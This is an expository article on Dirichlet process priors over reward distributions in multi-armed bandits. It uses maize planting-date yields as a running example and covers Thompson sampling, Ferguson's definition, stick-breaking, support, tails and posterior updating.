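# Dirichlet process priors over reward distributions

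## Reward distributions, bandit problems and Bayesian updating

A Dirichlet process prior is a probability distribution whose draws are themselves probability distributions. In bandit problems and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions pay off by trying them, it represents the agent's uncertainty about the distribution of each action's rewards. Most Bayesian methods for these problems assume a shape for that distribution, such as a Gaussian, and learn only its parameters, such as the mean and variance. With a Dirichlet process, the agent learns the shape too. Thomas Ferguson introduced the process in *Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* (1973), and Vashishtha and Maillard used it to choose actions in bandit problems in *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (2025). The process generalises the Bayesian calculation for coin flips,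 which allows only two outcomes and is too limited for problems such as farming, where rewards can take many values.

### Seven planting dates

A farmer growing maize without irrigation has to pick a planting date, which affects the weather the crop meets over the three to six months it needs to grow. Nobody can forecast that weather, so the same date brings a good harvest one year and almost nothing another year. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, treated each date as having its own unknown distribution of yields. They simulated harvests in DSSAT, a crop simulator that generates daily weather from historical records, using the shallow sandy soils that many smallholders face. Bad advice can leave a subsistence farmer without enough food for the year, which is a good reason to learn in a simulator first.

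A million simulated seasons for each of four dates gave these yields:

| Planting day | Mean yield (kg/ha) | Mean over the worst fifth of seasons (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3016 | 448 |
| 72 | 3273 | 627 |
| 87 | 3629 | 1059 |
| 102 | 3586 | 1515 |

In *From Optimality to Robustness*, Baudry, Saux and Maillard (2021) widened the choice to seven planting dates. The third is the best, with a mean of 3630 kg/ha. The agent does not know any of the means and has to find a good date by trying them.

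This is a bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about them only by playing. There are $K$ actions, called arms. Arm $k$ has a reward distribution $\nu_k$ with mean $\mu_k$, and each time the agent picks that arm it observes one reward, drawn from $\nu_k$ independently of the past. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given. The distributions stay the same over time, which is an idealisation for planting dates, since a changing climate would shift them.

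The standard measure of performance is regret, the expected reward that the agent loses by not always playing the best arm. Write $\mu^*$ for the largest mean, $\Delta_k = \mu^* - \mu_k$ for the gap of arm $k$, and $N_k(T)$ for the number of times the agent has played arm $k$ in $T$ steps. Then

$$R_T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k \, \mathbb{E}[N_k(T)].$$

The gaps for the four dates in the table are 613, 356, 0 and 43 kg/ha. Ten plantings on each of the three inferior dates add up to 10,120 kg/ha of regret, of which the ten on day 102 contribute only 430. Repeatedly playing a clearly worse arm therefore adds far more regret than confusing two nearly equal ones.

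Frequentist regret treats the reward distributions as fixed, and a frequentist guarantee must hold for every problem in a stated class. Bayesian regret averages over problems drawn from the agent's prior. A Bayesian guarantee is weaker for any single problem, because an algorithm can have low average regret and still do badly on a problem to which the prior gives little weight.

### Bernoulli rewards

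The simplest rewards take only the values 0 and 1. Suppose the farmer only records whether a harvest exceeded three tonnes per hectare. The rewards for each date then follow a Bernoulli distribution with one unknown number, the probability $\theta$ of a good harvest. The Bernoulli distributions form a parametric family, a set of distributions indexed by finitely many numbers. The Gaussians are another parametric family, indexed by a mean and a variance.

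A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. After seeing data it computes the posterior by Bayes' rule: it multiplies the prior density at each $\theta$ by the probability of the data under that $\theta$, then rescales so that the total is one. The usual prior for a success probability is the Beta distribution,

$$p(\theta) = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)}\,\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1,$$

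where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$. With $a=b=1$ the density is flat, so every success probability is equally plausible at the start.

A sequence of $s$ successes and $f$ failures has probability $\theta^s(1-\theta)^f$. Multiplying this by the Beta$(a,\,b)$ prior only changes the exponents, to $a+s-1$ and $b+f-1$, so the posterior is Beta$(a+s,\,b+f)$. A prior is called conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here. The agent can therefore discard the history and keep two running counts.

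Say the farmer plants on one date for seven seasons and gets five good harvests. Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(6,3). The mean rises from 0.5 to 6/9, about 0.67, and the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.15. An eighth season with a poor harvest gives Beta(6,4), with mean 0.6. The posterior mean after seven seasons lies between the prior mean of 0.5 and the observed frequency of 5/7, and it is exactly their weighted average:

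$$\frac{6}{9} = \frac{2}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{7}{9}\cdot\frac{5}{7}.$$

The weights are in the ratio 2 to 7. A Beta(1,1) prior counts for as much as two observations, one success and one failure, which is why people call $a$ and $b$ pseudo-counts.

### Thompson sampling

A posterior for each arm does not determine which arm to play. The greedy rule, which plays the arm with the highest posterior mean, can get stuck on an inferior arm, as Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. Suppose three arms have true success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a flat prior on each. If the agent tries the worst arm first and it succeeds twice, that arm's posterior mean is 0.75, while the other two remain at 0.5. The agent then keeps playing the worst arm, its estimate settles near 0.7, and the better arms may never be tried.

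In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one success probability from each arm's posterior at each step, instead of using the posterior mean. It then plays the arm with the largest draw and updates that arm's counts. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for allocating medical treatments. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, first proved that the method's regret is asymptotically the lowest possible for Bernoulli rewards.

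A second example from Russo and colleagues shows why the randomness in Thompson sampling is useful. Arm 1 has 600 successes in 1000 trials, arm 2 has 400 in 1000, and arm 3 has 2 in only 5. With flat priors the posteriors are Beta(601,401), Beta(401,601) and Beta(3,4). Arm 3 has a mean of about 0.43, far below arm 1, but its posterior is so wide that it has an 18% chance of being the best arm. Thompson sampling plays arm 3 with probability 0.18, arm 1 with probability 0.82 and arm 2 almost never, because it always plays each arm with exactly the posterior probability that the arm is optimal. A scheme that occasionally picked an arm uniformly at random would waste as many of those trials on arm 2 as it used on arm 3.

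The draw is a plausible value of the success probability, not a simulated next reward, which would be 0 or 1 and would add the noise of a single outcome to the comparison. For other kinds of reward, the agent likewise draws one complete model of each arm from the posterior, computes the mean reward under each model, and takes the arm with the largest mean. It therefore needs a posterior over models and a way to sample from it.

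### Rewards with finitely many values

Suppose the farmer records yields rounded to 0, 2, 4 or 6 tonnes per hectare. An arm now has a vector of unknown probabilities $(p_1,\dots,p_m)$, one for each possible value, adding up to one. The counterpart of the Beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution, with a positive parameter $\alpha_i$ for each value and density

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_m)}{\Gamma(\alpha_1)\cdots\Gamma(\alpha_m)}\; p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\cdots p_m^{\alpha_m-1}.$$

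For $m=2$ this is the Beta distribution. Let $\alpha$ be the sum of the parameters and $m_i=\alpha_i/\alpha$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i] = m_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_i) = \frac{m_i(1-m_i)}{\alpha+1}.$$

The proportions $m_i$ fix the average and the total $\alpha$ fixes how tightly the draws cluster around it.

Updating works as before. If value $i$ has come up $c_i$ times, the probability of the data is proportional to $p_1^{c_1}\cdots p_m^{c_m}$, and multiplying by the density adds each count to its exponent. The posterior is Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha_i + c_i$. Put differently, each new reward adds 1 to the parameter of the value observed and leaves the others alone. Six seasons with yields 0, 4, 4, 2, 0 and 4, starting from a flat prior with every parameter equal to 1, give the following:

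| Yield (t/ha) | Prior parameter | Times observed | Posterior parameter | Posterior mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The expected yield under the posterior is 2.6 t/ha, between the six-season average of 2.33 and the prior expectation of 3. The probability of a 4-tonne harvest has a posterior standard deviation of 0.15. Multiplying the parameters by ten, to Dirichlet(30,20,40,10), would keep the same mean probabilities and cut that standard deviation to 0.05.

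In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a probability vector for each arm and computes the mean yield under it. For example, a draw of (0.25, 0.20, 0.45, 0.10) gives 2.8 t/ha. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues use the same flat prior and update for rewards with a known, finite set of values.

Drawing the vector is easy. Take independent gamma variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$, where $Z_i$ has shape $\alpha_i$ and scale 1, and divide each by their sum:

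$$p_i = \frac{Z_i}{Z_1+\dots+Z_m}.$$

The result has the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$. This is also the route by which Ferguson introduces the distribution, and it gives a one-line proof of the fact on which everything later depends. The sum of two independent gamma variables with the same scale is again a gamma variable, whose shape is the sum of the two shapes. So if someone stops distinguishing between values 1 and 2 and looks only at $p_1+p_2$, the shorter vector is still Dirichlet:

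$$(p_1+p_2,\,p_3,\dots,p_m) \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_1+\alpha_2,\,\alpha_3,\dots,\alpha_m).$$

In the maize example, merging 0 with 2 and 4 with 6 turns Dirichlet(3,2,4,1) into Beta(5,5) for the probability of a poor harvest. Merging before updating gives the same distribution, since the flat prior on four values becomes Beta(2,2), and three poor and three good harvests update it to Beta(5,5).

Because of the same property, a flat prior depends on how rewards are rounded. A flat prior on four values becomes Beta(2,2) when the values are merged into two pairs, while a flat prior on two values is Beta(1,1). The effect is large when rounding is fine. Yields up to 10 t/ha in steps of 10 kg make a thousand classes, and a flat prior over them weighs as much as a thousand observations. After the six seasons above, the expected yield would be about 4.98 t/ha, close to the prior mean of 5, even though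 the six harvests averaged 2.33. A prior meant for unrounded rewards has to keep the same total weight however finely the range is divided.

### Yields that fit no standard family

Real yields are not limited to 0 and 1 or to a short list of known values, so the usual next step is a continuous parametric family. The Gaussian is the first candidate because it too has convenient conjugate priors, but it fits the simulated maize yields poorly. Both papers by Baudry and colleagues describe histograms with several peaks, one of them at or near zero for the years of failed harvest, and the seven-date study also reports that they typically have a long right tail. A single Gaussian fitted to such data puts probability on negative yields and smooths away the peak from failed harvests.

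The shape of the reward distribution matters even though regret depends only on the means. An agent has to know how far the average of a few harvests could be from the true mean, and that depends on the spread and on rare values. If the model understates this uncertainty, the agent can drop a good date after two bad years, and if it overstates it, the agent tests poor dates for too long. A farmer who fears hunger also cares about more than the mean. In the table above, day 87 has the highest average yield, but in the worst fifth of seasons day 102 yields almost 50% more.

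General rewards can be converted to Bernoulli rewards. In the standard version for rewards between 0 and 1, given in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent observes a reward $r$, flips a coin that lands heads with probability $r$, and updates the Beta posterior with the result. The flip has the same mean as the reward, so the agent still learns which arm is best. It learns slowly because 0-or-1 rewards have the largest variance of any rewards between 0 and 1 with the same mean. In Saux's thesis, *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024), simulations on the seven planting dates gave this method roughly three times the regret of methods that use the yields directly.

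Another option is to give up on the shape and assume only that large deviations are rare. A reward $X$ is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian if

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda (X-\mathbb{E}[X])}\right] \le e^{\sigma^2\lambda^2/2} \quad \text{for every real } \lambda.$$

A Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets this condition with equality, and many regret guarantees assume it. Any bounded reward satisfies it with $\sigma$ equal to half the reward's range, so maize yields between 0 and 10 t/ha satisfy it with $\sigma = 5$ t/ha. Saux's thesis nevertheless lists it among the conditions that maize yields hardly fit. The condition is nearly useless with so large a $\sigma$, which exceeds the mean yield of every date and is more than a hundred times the gap between the two best dates in the table.

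A more elaborate parametric family could allow for a spike at zero and several peaks, but the agent would have to know how many peaks to allow. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues point out that this number depends on weather, pests and disease, none of which the farmer knows when planting. Such a family would also usually not be conjugate. Vashishtha and Maillard note that outside a few special cases, such as Bernoulli and Gaussian rewards, the posterior has no closed form, so the agent must use approximate sampling, which is computationally intensive and can easily make Thompson sampling perform worse.

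## The Dirichlet process as a prior over reward distributions

Ferguson (1973) wanted a prior over distributions to cover a large set of distributions and have an analytically manageable posterior. He noted that a prior often gains one property at the expense of the other. For example, a conjugate prior on Gaussians has a manageable posterior but covers only Gaussians, while a prior on distributions with any number of peaks covers many more shapes but usually lacks a manageable posterior. The Dirichlet process has both properties because it applies the Dirichlet calculation for finitely many values to every way of dividing the reward range into cells.

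### Ferguson's definition

The prior has two ingredients. The base distribution $F_0$ is the agent's prior guess at the reward distribution. The concentration $\alpha$ is a positive number that measures how firmly the agent holds that guess. A random distribution $F$ follows the Dirichlet process DP$(\alpha, F_0)$ if, for every division of the reward range into finitely many non-overlapping cells $B_1,\dots,B_k$,

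$$\big(F(B_1),\dots,F(B_k)\big) \sim \mathrm{Dir}\big(\alpha F_0(B_1),\dots,\alpha F_0(B_k)\big),$$

where $F(B)$ is the probability that $F$ gives to the cell $B$. Teh, in *Dirichlet Process*, compares the name with that of the Gaussian process, whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian.

Suppose maize yields between 0 and 10 t/ha are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with $F_0$ uniform and $\alpha = 2$. The probabilities of the lower and upper halves of the range then follow Dir(1, 1). With ten equal cells, each parameter is 0.2, and with a thousand classes of 10 kg/ha each, it is 0.002. The parameters always add up to 2, whereas under a flat prior on rounded yields, with every parameter equal to 1, the total grows as the rounding gets finer.

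The definition imposes a requirement for each of infinitely many partitions, and these requirements could conflict. The merging property of the Dirichlet distribution prevents this. In the example, the four quarters of the range follow Dir(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Merging the first two and the last two gives Dir(1, 1), which is what the definition requires for the halves. Merging adds parameters, so the parameter of a cell must equal the sum of the parameters of its parts. A flat prior, with the parameter 1 for every cell, violates this condition. The choice $\alpha F_0(B)$ satisfies it because probabilities add in the same way.

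Two partitions that cut the range in different places can be compared through a third that makes all the cuts. If one cuts at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, the third has three cells, with probabilities distributed as Dir(0.8, 0.4, 0.8). Merging the last two cells gives Beta(0.8, 1.2) for rewards below 0.4, and merging the first two gives Beta(1.2, 0.8) for rewards below 0.6, as required. Any finite collection of sets can be cut into common pieces like this. Ferguson combined this fact with Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which constructs a random process from consistent finite-dimensional distributions, to show that the Dirichlet process exists.

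Sethuraman (1994), in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors*, pointed out a difficulty in that argument. In a probability distribution, the probability of the union of any infinite sequence of disjoint sets must also equal the sum of their probabilities. Ferguson's argument shows that this holds with probability one for each sequence separately, but there are uncountably many sequences, so the exceptions taken together might not have probability zero. A further theorem resolves this on the real line. Sethuraman's construction, described below, avoids the problem by defining each draw explicitly.

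### How far draws stray from the base distribution

To find the mean and variance of the probability of a single set $A$, divide the range into $A$ and everything else. With two cells the Dirichlet distribution is a Beta distribution, so

$$F(A) \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\alpha F_0(A),\ \alpha(1-F_0(A))\big).$$

The Dirichlet formulas for the mean and variance, with $F_0(A)$ as the proportion, then give

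$$\mathbb{E}[F(A)] = F_0(A), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(F(A)) = \frac{F_0(A)\,(1-F_0(A))}{\alpha+1}.$$

The mean formula holds for every set, so the average of all draws is exactly $F_0$. The concentration affects only the spread around it.

With $\alpha=2$, $F_0$ uniform on $[0,1]$ and $A=[0,0.5]$, $F(A)$ follows Beta(1, 1), which has mean 0.5, variance $0.25/3 \approx 0.083$ and standard deviation about 0.29. Under this prior, the probability of a yield below 5 t/ha is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The probability of the lowest tenth of the range follows Beta(0.2, 1.8), which has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.17. This distribution is very skewed, with half of all draws giving that tenth less than 1.5% of the probability and a minority giving it a large share.

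Ferguson's moment formulas also give the covariance between the probabilities of two disjoint sets $A$ and $B$, $-F_0(A)F_0(B)/(\alpha+1)$. It is never positive and does not depend on how far apart the sets are. If $F_0$ is uniform over ten equal cells, the probabilities of any two cells have correlation $-1/9$, whether the cells are adjacent or at opposite ends. A Dirichlet process prior therefore does not encode the idea that if yields near 3.0 t/ha are common, yields near 3.2 t/ha are too, which a farmer would probably expect.

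### Stick-breaking

The definition gives the distribution of any finite set of cell probabilities but not a way to generate a whole draw. Sethuraman's stick-breaking construction provides one. It treats the total probability as a stick of length 1.

1. Draw a location $Y_1$ from $F_0$ and a fraction $V_1$ from Beta$(1,\alpha)$. Break off the fraction $V_1$ of the stick and place that much probability at $Y_1$.
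2. Draw a new location $Y_2$ from $F_0$ and a new fraction $V_2$ from Beta$(1,\alpha)$. Break off the fraction $V_2$ of what remains and place it at $Y_2$.
3. Continue without end.

The resulting distribution is

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} w_i\,\delta_{Y_i}, \qquad w_i = V_i\prod_{j<i}(1-V_j),$$

where $\delta_y$ puts all its probability on the point $y$. For example, suppose the first three fractions are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.5 and the first three locations are 0.61, 0.23 and 0.88. Then $F$ puts 0.4 at 0.61, 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 at 0.23, and 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 at 0.88. The remaining 0.225 goes to later points.

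Why does this produce a Dirichlet process? After the first break, the rest of the procedure is a fresh copy of the whole, scaled down. In distribution, therefore,

$$F = V\,\delta_Y + (1-V)\,F',$$

where $F'$ has the same distribution as $F$ and is independent of $V$ and $Y$. Sethuraman showed that the Dirichlet cell probabilities solve this equation and that nothing else does. The two halves of the range with $\alpha=2$ illustrate the first part. Suppose the lower half has probability Beta(1, 1) under $F'$. If $Y$ lands in the lower half, the gamma representation of the Dirichlet distribution turns this into Beta(2, 1), with density $2x$. If $Y$ lands in the upper half, the result is Beta(1, 2), with density $2(1-x)$. Each happens half the time, and the average of the two densities is 1, which is Beta(1, 1) again. The solution is unique because each pass through the equation multiplies the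 difference between two candidate solutions by another factor $1-V$, which drives it to zero.

In *The origins of the stick breaking representation for Dirichlet priors* (2017), Sethuraman dates the discovery of the stick-breaking construction to 1978, some time before its publication, and adds that it nearly appeared in Ferguson's 1973 paper. Ferguson had written a draw as a weighted sum of points, but with the weights in decreasing order, which makes them much harder to handle.

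Each break removes on average a fraction $1/(\alpha+1)$ of the remaining stick, so the expected length left after $n$ breaks is $(\alpha/(\alpha+1))^n$. The concentration $\alpha$ therefore controls how many points carry most of the probability. The table compares four values of $\alpha$ for a uniform $F_0$ on $[0,1]$.

| Concentration $\alpha$ | Average weight of the first point | Breaks until less than 1% is left, on average | Standard deviation of $F([0,0.5])$ |
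|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 95 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 924 | 0.04 |

At $\alpha=0.1$ a typical draw is close to a single spike at a random yield. Under such a prior the farmer believes that a planting date gives nearly the same harvest every year but does not know what that harvest is. Before any data arrive, a small concentration therefore expresses a strong belief about how little harvests vary, not ignorance about everything. At $\alpha=200$ a draw consists of many hundreds of tiny spikes, and its cumulative distribution function lies close to that of $F_0$. Because $\alpha$ sets both how coarse the draws are and how far they lie from $F_0$, the prior cannot express a belief that the reward distribution is spread over hundreds of values and also far from $F_0$.

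A computer can generate only finitely many points of a draw from a Dirichlet process, so the usual fix is to stop after a set number and give the last point all the remaining weight. *Bayesian reinforcement learning with Dirichlet processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) used 100 points for $\alpha=2$ and 300 for $\alpha=20$. The expected weight on the last point is then about $4\times10^{-18}$ for $\alpha=2$ and $5\times10^{-7}$ for $\alpha=20$, too little to matter for a bounded reward.

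### Draws are discrete

Every draw $F$ puts all of its probability on a countable set of points, even when $F_0$ is continuous. These points are random and differ from draw to draw, so if $F_0$ is uniform, any yield that the farmer names in advance, say exactly 0.5, has probability zero under $F$ with probability one.

Because $F$ is discrete, two rewards drawn from it are exactly equal with probability $1/(\alpha+1)$ on average, which is 1/3 for $\alpha=2$. Real yields measured to the gram almost never repeat, except for failed harvests at zero.

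Ferguson gave an example where this discreteness ruins the analysis. A statistician wants to test whether data on $[0,1]$ come from a uniform distribution, and represents the alternative by a Dirichlet process with a uniform base. The only sensible Bayesian test is then to reject uniformity exactly when two observations are equal. A hundred distinct values all below 0.1 would not count against uniformity.

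Ferguson concluded that statisticians still needed a prior whose draws are continuous, and Dirichlet process mixtures later met that need by smoothing the point masses in each draw. He also listed problems in which ties play no essential role, including estimating means, quantiles and variances. Bandit problems are mostly of this kind, since Thompson sampling uses only the mean of each sampled distribution.

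### Which distributions the prior can reach

A prior on the mean and variance of a normal distribution supports only normal distributions, so it permanently rules out every other shape, whereas the Dirichlet process has a large support (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Dirichlet process*). The support consists of the distributions that draws approach arbitrarily closely with positive probability, so it depends on how closeness is defined. Two distributions are close in the weak sense if a chosen finite list of bounded continuous functions have nearly the same averages under both. Ferguson showed that, in this sense, the support of DP$(\alpha,F_0)$ on the real line is every distribution whose own support lies within that of $F_0$. A uniform base on $[0,1]$ therefore allows bimodal, skewed and spiky reward distributions, as long as no reward falls outside $[0,1]$.

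A Dirichlet density with positive parameters is positive wherever all the cell probabilities are positive. For example, if the cells are the four quarters of the reward range and $\alpha=4$, the cell probabilities might follow Dir(1, 1, 1, 1). If the true distribution has two peaks and gives the quarters probabilities 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15, a draw from the prior falls within 0.05 of each of the first three with probability $6\times 0.1^3 = 0.6\%$, because the density over those three probabilities is constant and equal to 6. This probability stays positive for finer cells and tighter tolerances but shrinks quickly, so a distribution can be in the prior's support even when the prior puts very little probability near it.

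A set of spikes can approximate a smooth distribution. For example, 100 spikes of weight 0.01 at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995 approximate the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The probability of a reward below any threshold differs from the uniform value by at most 0.005, or by at most 0.0005 with 1,000 spikes spaced the same way. For bounded rewards, the mean and the probabilities of intervals also converge as the number of spikes grows.

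Total variation distance is a stricter measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. The set of points where the spikes sit has probability 1 under the discrete distribution and 0 under the uniform distribution, so the distance is 1, the maximum, however many spikes there are. For the same reason, a draw from the Dirichlet process has no density, so the agent cannot use the draw to compute the relative likelihood of two particular yields.

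Ferguson also considered an intermediate notion of closeness, in which the probabilities of any finite list of sets must be close. The support then shrinks to the distributions that give probability zero to every set that has probability zero under $F_0$. When $F_0$ is uniform, this support excludes a date that always yields exactly 0.5, because every draw gives the point 0.5 probability zero. The weak support includes it, since a draw can put nearly all its weight in a tiny interval around 0.5. Vashishtha's thesis at one point states the narrower result for weak closeness, but its later lemma on the choice of base distribution has the correct version.

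### Draws have lighter tails than the base

Weak closeness controls the mean only when rewards are bounded. Moving 0.1% of the probability to a reward of 10,000 barely changes a distribution in the weak sense but raises its mean by about 10. The tails of the draws therefore matter when rewards are unbounded. Doss and Sellke (1982) proved in *The Tails of Probabilities Chosen From A Dirichlet Prior* that, with probability one, a draw has much smaller tails than its base distribution.

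The standard example is a Cauchy base, a bell-shaped distribution with such heavy tails that it has no mean. The probability that a Cauchy variable exceeds $x$ is about $1/(\pi x)$ for large $x$. Vashishtha works out the bounds for draws from the process. For any $r>1$ and all sufficiently large $x$,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r\pi}{\alpha}\,x\log\log x\Big) \;\le\; 1-F(x) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{x}{(\log x)^r}\Big),$$

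where $1-F(x)$ is the probability of a reward above $x$ under the draw. The tails are almost exponential.

Stick-breaking makes this intuitive. With a Cauchy base, only about one location in 314 is above 100, so the first such location usually appears after hundreds of breaks, when almost none of the stick is left. For $\alpha=1$, the probability of a reward above 100 under a draw follows a Beta distribution with parameters of about 0.003 and 0.997, and its median is roughly $10^{-95}$. The average of this probability over draws is still 0.003, as the mean formula requires, because in a few draws one of the earliest and heaviest spikes is above 100.

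A heavy-tailed base therefore does not express a belief in heavy-tailed rewards. When $F_0$ is standard Cauchy, a Cauchy reward distribution lies in the weak support, but no draw has tails like it. The draws even have finite means, although $F_0$ has none. These means can still be extreme, because they follow a standard Cauchy distribution themselves. By the stick-breaking equation, the mean $m$ of a draw satisfies $m = VY + (1-V)m'$ in distribution, where $m'$ is an independent copy of $m$. A weighted average of two independent standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, so that distribution solves the equation, and Sethuraman's uniqueness argument shows that it is the only solution. About one draw in 157 therefore has a mean above 100 or below −100, whatever the concentration. An agent that needs plausible sampled means needs a light-tailed base distribution.

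## How observed rewards update the prior

The prior has $\alpha=2$ and a uniform base on $[0,1]$, where 1 stands for a yield of 10 t/ha. The farmer plants on the same date for three seasons. The first two harvests fail completely and the third yields 8 t/ha, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.8. By the main theorem of Ferguson's 1973 paper, the agent's updated belief about the reward distribution is another Dirichlet process, with parameters found by adding one unit of weight at each observed reward.

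### The posterior formula

Let $F$ follow DP$(\alpha,F_0)$, let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent rewards drawn from $F$, and let $F_n$ be their empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of them. Then

$$F \mid X_1,\dots,X_n \;\sim\; \mathrm{DP}\!\left(\alpha+n,\ \frac{\alpha F_0+nF_n}{\alpha+n}\right).$$

The formula is easier to use with the two parameters multiplied together. The prior is then a total weight of $\alpha$, spread over the reward range in the shape of $F_0$. Each reward $x$ adds a weight of 1 at the point $x$. After $n$ rewards the total weight is $\alpha+n$, which is the new concentration, and dividing by it gives the new base distribution. In the farmer's three seasons the base changes as follows:

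| Rewards so far | Concentration | Share spread uniformly | Share at 0 | Share at 0.8 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0.8 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The last expected reward is $0.4\times0.5+0.4\times0+0.2\times0.8=0.36$, or 3.6 t/ha. This is also the average of the prior mean, 0.5, and the mean of the three harvests, 0.267, weighted 2 to 3. Ferguson therefore interpreted $\alpha$ as the agent's confidence in the prior guess, measured in observations.

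The posterior describes the probabilities of particular outcomes as well as the mean. The posterior weight at 0 is 2 and the weight on all other rewards is 3, so the probability of a failed harvest (zero reward) follows Beta(2, 3), with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. For a yield above 3 t/ha, the prior weights are 1.4 above the threshold and 0.6 below it. The data add 1 and 2, so the probability follows Beta(2.4, 2.6). The farmer can choose any other threshold later and get its Beta distribution from the same posterior.

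Ferguson also showed that the best estimate of the median reward, if the loss is the absolute error, is the median of the posterior base distribution. Here that is 0.25, halfway between the prior median of 0.5 and the sample median of 0. (The halfway position is a coincidence of these numbers.)

### Bernoulli rewards as a special case

When the base distribution allows only rewards of 0 and 1, the update is exactly the Beta–Bernoulli update. Suppose the prior puts weight $a$ at 1 and weight $b$ at 0, so that $\alpha=a+b$. Every draw $F$ is then a Bernoulli distribution whose success probability $F(\{1\})$ follows Beta$(a,b)$. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the weights are $a+s$ and $b+f$, so the success probability follows Beta$(a+s,\,b+f)$. The farmer who started from Beta(1,1) and saw five good harvests in seven seasons ends with Beta(6,3), as before.

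Clayton and Berry's *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits* studies a choice between an arm with a Dirichlet process prior and an arm with a known mean. Most of the bandit literature at the time assumed Bernoulli rewards, and they wanted a model that included that case but also allowed other outcomes. The model also covers yields rounded to 0, 2, 4 or 6 t/ha. A uniform base on those four values, with $\alpha=4$, gives the flat Dirichlet prior and its counting rule.

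### Proof for one reward, then for many

If the agent learns only which cell of a partition the reward fell in, the counting rule for finitely many values adds 1 to that cell's parameter. The agent sees the exact reward, but Ferguson proved that the exact value reveals nothing more about the cell probabilities than the cell does, so the update is the same.

The probability that a single reward falls in a set $A$ is $F_0(A)$, because the probability given $F$ is $F(A)$, and the average of $F(A)$ over the prior is $F_0(A)$.

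Let $B_1,\dots,B_k$ be any partition and $A$ any set. Splitting each cell into the parts inside and outside $A$ gives a finer partition, whose probabilities are jointly Dirichlet because the definition applies to every partition. With probability $F_0(B_j\cap A)$ the reward lands in $B_j\cap A$, and the counting rule adds 1 to the parameter of that piece. Merging the pieces back into the original cells adds their parameters, so $B_j$ ends up with $\alpha F_0(B_j)+1$ and every other cell keeps its original parameter, regardless of $A$.

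Under the prior, the probabilities of the lower and upper halves of the yield range follow Dir(1, 1). If the agent learns that the reward was between 0.75 and 0.85, the range divides into the lower half, this interval and the rest of the upper half, with prior parameters 1, 0.2 and 0.8. The observation raises 0.2 to 1.2, and merging the two upper pieces gives Dir(1, 2) for the halves. If the agent learns instead that the reward was between 0.79 and 0.81, the posterior parameters are 1, 1.04 and 0.96, and merging gives Dir(1, 2) again, as it would if the interval were narrowed further.

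This suggests that after a reward of exactly $x$ the cell probabilities follow

$$\mathrm{Dir}\big(\alpha F_0(B_1)+\delta_x(B_1),\ \dots,\ \alpha F_0(B_k)+\delta_x(B_k)\big),$$

where $\delta_x(B)$ is 1 if $B$ contains $x$ and 0 otherwise. To confirm it, average this candidate over all the rewards $x$ in a set $A$, with $x$ distributed as $F_0$. The candidate depends on $x$ only through the cell that contains it, so the average is a sum with one term per cell, weighted by $F_0(B_j\cap A)$. That is exactly the joint probability from the splitting argument. The match holds for every $A$, so the candidate is the correct conditional distribution. It also holds for every partition, so by definition $F$ given $x$ is a Dirichlet process with total weight $\alpha F_0+\delta_x$.

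The general case follows by induction. The rewards are independent given $F$, so the agent can use the posterior after each reward as the prior for the next. Each reward $X_i$ adds a unit point mass $\delta_{X_i}$ to the parameter of the Dirichlet process, which after $n$ rewards is $\alpha F_0+\delta_{X_1}+\dots+\delta_{X_n}=\alpha F_0+nF_n$.

### Conditioning without densities

For the success probability of a Bernoulli arm, the agent multiplied a prior density by the probability of the data, but it cannot do the same with a Dirichlet process prior. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics* (Rivoirard, 2022) derives this multiplication form of Bayes' rule under the condition that a single σ-finite measure $\mu$ dominates all the candidate distributions, meaning that each of them has a density with respect to $\mu$. A measure is σ-finite if countably many pieces of finite weight cover the whole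 range. For Gaussians, $\mu$ can be ordinary length, and for Bernoulli distributions it can be a weight of 1 on each of the two outcomes.

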